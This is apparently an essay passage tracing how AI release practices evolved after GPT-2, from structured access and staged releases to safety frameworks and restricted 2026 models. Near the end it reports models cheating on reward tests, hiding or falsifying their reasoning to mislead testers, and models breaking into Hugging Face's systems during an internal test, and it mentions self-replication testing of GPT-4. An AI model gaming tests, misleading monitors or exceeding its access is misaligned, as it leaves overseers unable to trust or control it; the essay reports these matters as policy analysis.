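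GPT-2's influence is easier to see in the conditions OpenAI attached to GPT-3 access. Before a customer could launch an application, OpenAI reviewed who would use it, how the customer would deal with misuse, and how freely people could generate text with it. It considered an application especially risky if anyone could use it to produce large amounts of text on any subject. It also banned astroturfing, the faking of public support that had worried Eric Zelikman in 2019. Any company might ban spam, but reviewing every application slows sales. OpenAI would probably have sold access to GPT-3 even if it had published GPT-2 in full on the first day, but the 2019 debate probably made the conditions stricter.

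It also led OpenAI to concentrate on the wrong kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Miles Brundage and seven co-authors, traced the company's work on misuse back to GPT-2 and the 2018 report on malicious uses. One co-author, Steven Adler, had also co-written the Partnership on AI's account of its 2019 dinner about publishing research. OpenAI had designed its first safeguards largely around political deception. It limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because earlier propaganda campaigns had used long articles. A trial then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

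By then, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI learned this by monitoring its customers, which it could not do with people who had downloaded GPT-2.

### From withholding information to controlling use

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

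The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, through the model's design or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version. Without them, a user could retrain the model until it no longer refused harmful requests.

Shevlane uses a Microsoft chatbot, DialoGPT, to show why withholding part of a system works badly. Its developers worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the final code needed to generate text. People who found a substitute for the code online could use the chatbot without limits, and people who could not replace it could not use the chatbot. Publishing more or less of the system would not have restricted users to harmless uses.

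Shevlane wanted the debate about publication norms to focus on how people use a model, as well as on what researchers disclose. Shevlane cites the Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations as part of the approach that needed reframing, so the idea of structured access descends from the earlier guidance. But OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3 for a year and a half before Shevlane proposed it, partly for commercial reasons, as Shevlane acknowledges. The 2018 report had also proposed "central access" licensing a year before GPT-2. The guidance helped people understand and defend structured access, but there is little sign that it caused companies to adopt the practice.

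By June 2022 the approach had wide support among companies. In *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft endorsed principles drawn up by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs. AI21 had also limited the release of a text generator in 2019. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 hoped the principles would be useful for openly released models too, but several of the measures, such as limiting how many requests a customer can make, require a hosted service.

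Structured access leaves the developer with a lot of power. Shevlane replies that a company could hand decisions about access to an outside body, or a government could regulate those decisions. Structured access also depends on whoever holds that power using it well. xAI, for example, controlled access to Grok's image editor and still let users make sexual images of real women.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later moved to the model-hosting company Hugging Face and classified the options in more detail. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access:

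| Level | What people outside the company can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, except see any results the developer publishes | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
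| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, but without everything used to make it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Download everything, including the training data | BLOOM, by the BigScience research community |

Solaiman found that developers restricted access to language models more often after the staged release of GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally open, while large companies usually kept bigger ones closed.

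This timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI set an example, because models also became more valuable and more expensive to run over the same years, and Solaiman's list was not exhaustive. Across text, images and other media, the number of closed systems rose sharply after 2021, two years after the argument about GPT-2. Growing commercial competition explains that delay better than a precedent from 2019 does.

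A model's place on Solaiman's scale does not show how many people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should consider access separately from release. An open model can be too expensive for most researchers to run, while a closed model can be easy for the public to use through a simple website. Simple interfaces also help criminals, and developers of deepfake apps have built them on top of image models for people with no technical skill.

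### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and at first let only a limited number of trusted people use it. By May these users had made more than three million images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. It opened a beta version in July.

Fear of deepfakes directly affected what these users could do. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* said that the company rejected uploaded pictures containing realistic faces and attempts to create a likeness of a public figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reported that OpenAI had also prevented users from generating faces, because it feared fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. The company later allowed faces of people who did not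 exist. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* reported in September 2022 that users could edit pictures of real people too, after OpenAI built new ways to detect misuse.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* explains that the company also removed the most explicit images from the training data. This made it harder to use the model for sexual deepfakes.

DALL-E 2 passes two of the tests, because OpenAI widened access in steps and Brundage and Adler both worked on the release. But OpenAI did not mention GPT-2 when it introduced the model. Computing cost could explain the waiting list, and legal risk could explain the ban on celebrities, but neither explains as well why OpenAI rejected every realistic face, including the user's own. The fear of deepfakes certainly contributed here, and the precedents probably did too.

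The restriction on real faces lasted about five months. During that time, Stability AI released a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion, and published its weights. OpenAI lifted the restriction the following month. Competition may have influenced the decision, although OpenAI attributed it to better safeguards.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages too. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported in August that just over a thousand researchers had received the code, and that the system lacked DALL-E 2's filters for public figures. Stability AI also offered a hosted version before publishing the weights. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

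The leak exposed an important difference from GPT-2. OpenAI gave the public smaller models while it kept the full one for itself and a few partners. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said that the recommended public version differed from the researchers' version by only "a few extra training steps", so each of those researchers had almost exactly what the public was waiting for.

Even very trustworthy recipients cannot keep such a secret for long if there are enough of them. If each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is

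1 − (1 − p)^n.

For four partners with a chance of one in 1,000 each, this is about 0.4 percent. For 1,000 researchers it is 63 percent.

Stability AI published the weights with a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The release also included a filter for unwanted images, which users could adjust. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so many people could run it at home, where the company could not see what they did. In written evidence to Congress, Stability AI (2023) said it was committed to open release "to promote access for all".

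Releasing Stable Diffusion in stages made no visible difference to how people misused it. The stages lasted only weeks, which left little time to study the model, and users soon adapted the public version to make pornography. Anyone OpenAI had stopped from making a fake picture of a politician could now use Stable Diffusion instead.

### Leaked weights and missing details

Meta's LLaMA, released under a research licence, also leaked in 2023. The arrangement resembled the GPT-2 partnerships, but Meta had many more recipients and could not control each one's copy. Meta also had its own reasons for limiting the licence, including the chance to sell products based on LLaMA. The GPT-2 precedent made no visible difference to the result, though other developers did learn from the leak that requiring a signature does little to protect weights.

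OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023, than it had about GPT-2. It had withheld the largest GPT-2 model but published a paper describing how the models worked. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, detailed design, training data, training method or the computing power used. It attributes this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

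Other researchers had to guess at GPT-4's design. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) complains that OpenAI left out almost all the details needed to understand it, and speculates that the model might be a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each request.

OpenAI cited several of these precedents when it warned that people could use GPT-4 to mislead others. One was its own 2019 post about releasing the full GPT-2. Another was Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's article on deepfakes, which it cited for the idea of the liar's dividend when warning that a flood of false text could cast doubt on all information. It also cited the study by Sarah Kreps, Miles McCain and Brundage as evidence that earlier models could write misleading but persuasive text, although that study had found little change in readers' views.

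These citations support OpenAI's warnings about misuse but do not explain why it kept the details secret. The number of parameters in GPT-4 would be useful to a rival company, not to a propagandist. OpenAI could answer that helping rivals is dangerous because companies in a race may take less care over safety. It said it had spent six months on safety work before the launch partly to avoid speeding up such a race. Expert forecasters it consulted predicted that a quieter launch than GPT-3's and a further six-month delay would both reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

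Competition alone is enough to explain the missing details. The precedent may still have hindered science a little by making secrecy easier to defend, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Rebecca Crootof feared in 2019. OpenAI did offer to share more details with outside advisers, who would help it weigh secrecy against scientific value.

OpenAI was much more open about what could go wrong. It published GPT-4 with a system card, a long document on the model's risks and OpenAI's safety tests. The card resembles the unusually long statement about social effects that OpenAI wrote for GPT-3 under the NeurIPS rule. Both cover misuse and bias, but the only connection between them is the practice of disclosing risks when publishing a model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to reassure customers, so it isn't clear that the NeurIPS rule made a difference.

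The GPT-4 system card covered many risks besides disinformation. Testers examined whether the model could help people make weapons or break into computers. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found they could not do so effectively.

### Voice Engine and Sora

A year later, OpenAI held back Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, because of concerns about faked speech. VoCo, which needed about 20 minutes of recording, had raised the same concerns when Adobe demonstrated it in 2016.

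OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* describes a limited early release in November 2023 that offered customers six preset voices based on recordings by professional actors. OpenAI planned to let up to 100 developers create custom voices, but The Japan Times (2024) reported that the company cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators and others.

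OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes the terms the company set for these partners. They needed the original speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, and could not build services that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the system. For any wider release, it wanted a way to confirm that speakers had agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy.

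Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone recommended consent checks and watermarks for this kind of technology in 2019. OpenAI did not credit them or mention GPT-2, and instead cited its voluntary safety commitments and the danger of fake voices in an election year. Consent and watermarks are also fairly obvious ideas, so the resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI drew on the earlier work.

OpenAI's willingness to give up sales is better evidence. ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning, so OpenAI had both financial and competitive reasons for a wide release. Legal risk could explain its caution, since calls imitating Joe Biden's voice had reached voters in New Hampshire two months earlier. But OpenAI also said it wanted to start a public discussion, which had been one of its main aims with GPT-2. The 2019 precedent probably influenced the decision, although nobody can separate its effect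 from that of the Biden calls.

Withholding Voice Engine gave the public little protection because criminals could use a competitor's product. At the same time, OpenAI urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. This warning may have been more useful because banks could act on it whichever company's software the criminals used.

OpenAI treated video in much the same way. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024) notes that only selected testers could use its video generator, Sora, when the company announced it in February 2024. OpenAI released the next version by invitation. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* says the company was restricting uploads of pictures showing realistic people, as it had with DALL-E 2, and all uploads of video. The cost of generating video could explain the invitations but not the restriction on pictures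 of people. Fear of deepfakes clearly contributed to these limits, and it changed OpenAI's product more than its research papers.

### From bigger models to more users

With GPT-2, OpenAI released a small model to everyone first and then larger ones. From GPT-3 onwards, it usually kept the weights private and gave a few people access to a new model before admitting more. OpenAI had predicted that releasing models by size and sharing them with selected partners would become a foundation of responsible publishing, but sharing with partners lasted much better.

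Staging a release by user has a big practical advantage because the company can reverse it. The company can also study how people use its most capable model, whereas OpenAI could only guess how people would use the full GPT-2 from how they used the smaller versions.

OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 weights in 2019 but eventually made them public, and anyone can still study them. A company that stages a release by user normally ends up selling access to anyone, but it may never release the weights. It can keep this structured access in place for as long as it wants. Revenue explains why companies withhold weights indefinitely much better than the GPT-2 precedent does.

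### Safety frameworks and Mythos

OpenAI's GPT-2 team listed many considerations but had no rule for deciding when a model was safe enough to release. Companies have since tried to write such a rule in safety frameworks. In a framework, a company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes tests for them. It also sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must have stronger safeguards before it develops the model further or releases it.

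Frontier release practices resemble two proposals from 2019. Crootof wanted the field to agree on principles before commercial pressure set in, and Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested borrowing risk levels from biosafety. Anthropic based the levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, loosely on biosafety levels. But the company may not have got the idea from the debate about synthetic media, since anyone worried about dangerous biology would think of those levels.

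The precedents had no visible effect on frontier developers' frameworks or the laws about them. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, a substantial change from the voluntary guidance of 2019 to 2022. The law and the Partnership on AI's recommendations both rely heavily on disclosure, but there is no clear evidence that the recommendations led to the law.

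Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is more closely connected to GPT-2. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners, to help them defend computer systems. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, says the purpose was to give the whole software industry time to prepare.

The best evidence that frontier release practices descend from these precedents is that some of the same people were involved in both. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked on GPT-2 before helping to found Anthropic. Clark later wished that OpenAI had gathered more evidence for its warnings, and Anthropic supported its own warnings by pointing to specific software flaws.

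Anthropic brought back something like staging by size. Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public while acknowledging that Mythos was more capable. Anthropic then released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, both came from the same newer underlying model, but only Fable 5 was for general use, and it had more limits on what people could do.

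Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary programmers from using it to attack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group that defended computer networks and ran infrastructure. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, compared with almost nine months for the full GPT-2.

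In 2019, everyone who downloaded a model got the same version. Anthropic could now give two groups different versions of one model and change the rules later. Anthropic announced on its website that it was suspending access to both versions, and later restored it.

Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos, so revenue does not easily explain the decision, although the publicity was valuable. Legal risk and the cost of running the model could each have contributed. The computer security custom of warning software makers about flaws before making them public is a closer precedent than GPT-2. The experience with GPT-2 in 2019 probably helped Anthropic's leaders recognise the problem, and computer security gave them a better solution.

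Anthropic still restricts its strongest models. It says on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks".

### When the danger starts before release

OpenAI also shelved a model in September 2026, for a different reason. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The concern was how the model itself might behave, even if the user was honest.

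In 2019, OpenAI had worried almost entirely about people misusing GPT-2. The model could not deceive its developers or leave its assigned task to attack a computer, so nobody needed a rule for such behaviour. The synthetic media precedents include no real equivalent to shelving a model for its behaviour, and they had no visible effect on this decision.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) described a wider argument inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Many of the sources were anonymous and had strong views, so the article is better evidence that the argument exists than of how many employees hold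 each opinion.

The sources described two technical problems. The companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Both problems threaten the safety frameworks, because a threshold is useless if a model can mislead its testers.

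A company that stops releasing its best models would return to the "fully closed" end of Solaiman's scale. It could still sell products that use those models, such as scientific or business tools, without letting outsiders query the models directly. But closing a model does not remove this kind of danger. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

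All the precedents of 2019 and 2020 concern the moment of publication. GPT-2 was harmless while it stayed on OpenAI's computers, and authors wrote their NeurIPS statements after finishing the work. A publication norm offers almost no help with a model that is already dangerous during training. If companies treat such a norm as their main safeguard, it may even hinder them by drawing attention to the launch and away from the months of training before it.

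Companies still sometimes face the older question of whether to publish a discovery. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms.

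This is much closer to computer security practice than to the release of GPT-2, because the people who run computer systems can switch to stronger cryptography. The warning also has a drawback that Ovadya and Whittlestone identified for voice cloning, which is that telling skilled attackers a weakness exists gives them a good reason to look for it. The companies accepted this risk to get people to upgrade. The debate about synthetic media made no visible difference to the episode.

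Companies now restrict their strongest models mainly because of concerns about cyberattacks, biology and the models' own behaviour. Synthetic media has become a minor reason, and companies usually deal with it through filters. OpenAI made its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 generally available in 2026, for example, but checks the user's written request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. If any check fails, the user gets no picture.

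### Companies that still publish their weights

Several companies still publish the weights of very capable models, which suggests that the field did not adopt a norm of restraint after GPT-2. They include the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 and the French company Mistral, which released the weights of Large 4 in October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Large 4 has a trillion parameters, more than 600 times as many as the full GPT-2.

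Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Competition, which had led OpenAI to keep details of GPT-4 secret, therefore pushed Amazon towards openness.

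These releases do not show that the precedents failed everywhere, because the strongest open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Companies therefore have time to watch similar closed models in use before the public gets the weights of very capable models. This lag somewhat resembles a staged release across the whole industry, but nobody planned it or promised to check for harm between the stages. A company that publishes weights also sets its own date, regardless of what its competitors have learned. The example of GPT-2 made no visible difference to Mistral's and Amazon's decisions to publish.
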